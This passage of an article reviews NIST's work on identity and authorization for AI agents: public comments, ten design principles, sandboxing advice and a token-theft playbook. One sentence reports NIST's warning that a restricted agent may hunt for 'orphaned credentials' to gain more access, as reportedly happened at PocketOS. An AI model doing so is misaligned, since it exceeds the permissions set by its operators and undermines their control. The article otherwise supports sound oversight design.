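The paper comes closest to a prompt record in its aim to "track and maintain provenance of user prompts and data input sources". The stated purpose is to support decisions about what an agent may do, as PCAS does when it checks an action's sources before allowing it. Those decisions may only require knowing that a piece of text came from an outside customer. An investigator also needs the text itself, and a system could achieve NIST's aim without keeping the text of the customer's ticket.

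### What the responses showed

Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, said at a conference that the centre had received about 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. Its August blog post, *Back to the Future*, also draws on them.

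NIST reports broad agreement among enterprises and identity vendors that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It found that people instead commonly share their own credentials with agents, and that long-lived keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. It also warns that even a tightly restricted agent may look for "orphaned credentials" to get more access, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS.

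Respondents disagreed about how new the standards need to be. Galluzzo said that more of them wanted standards to evolve from existing ones than wanted something revolutionary. Comments under the August post show the same split. A commenter from the company Hushmesh argues that agents working across several organisations need a new architecture, because each organisation would otherwise have to trust the administrators of all the others. Another objects that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. This is correct, but it is a reason to add checks on each tool call rather than abandon permissions.

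There is also no consensus on where agents should run. NIST reports that many people think cloud platforms offer better security, but it expects people to keep running agents on their own computers. It recommends confining those agents to a restricted harness or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from mistakes.

NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that human approval is meant to provide, though many still regard that approval as fundamental to controlling agents. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggested in its comments that every request for extra permission should make sense without the surrounding conversation. A reviewer could then decide hours later, and an auditor could understand what the reviewer had approved. This would improve the record even if it didn't reduce the number of requests.

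NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate consultation on the security of AI agents, with similar results. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and runtime controls. Several called monitoring essential but immature. Many respondents sell such controls, so the ranking partly reflects their own products.

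### Ten principles and a guide to come

In October NIST published ten principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. An agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and it should be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be decided separately from the actions it attempts, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it can't alter.

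The summary mentions recording actions but not prompts or intent. Starting with actions would be sensible, since they are the part that others can verify, but it would leave the central question about the 4,812 records unanswered.

NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully satisfy all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for both businesses and consumers, although the February paper had concentrated on businesses. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop has no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The final product will be a practice guide with example designs, details of how the centre built them and the lessons it learned. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still lists it as "soliciting comments", now on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that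 a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

NIST has finished one related document, a playbook written with CISA for federal agencies and cloud providers. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) reports that the playbook recommends collecting information on token use and keeping logs that can support an investigation. It deals mainly with digitally signed tokens, so the static API keys that many agents use are largely outside its scope. The recommended logs would help an investigator detect a stolen token, but the svc-support token was valid and had not been stolen.

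None of this gives a company a standard for certifying an agent. Yet a commenter under NIST's August post described a product for agents as "remarkably NIST compliant", with a score of 46 out of 47, without naming the requirements. Buyers should ask which document such a claim refers to, because the practice guide for agent identity doesn't exist yet.
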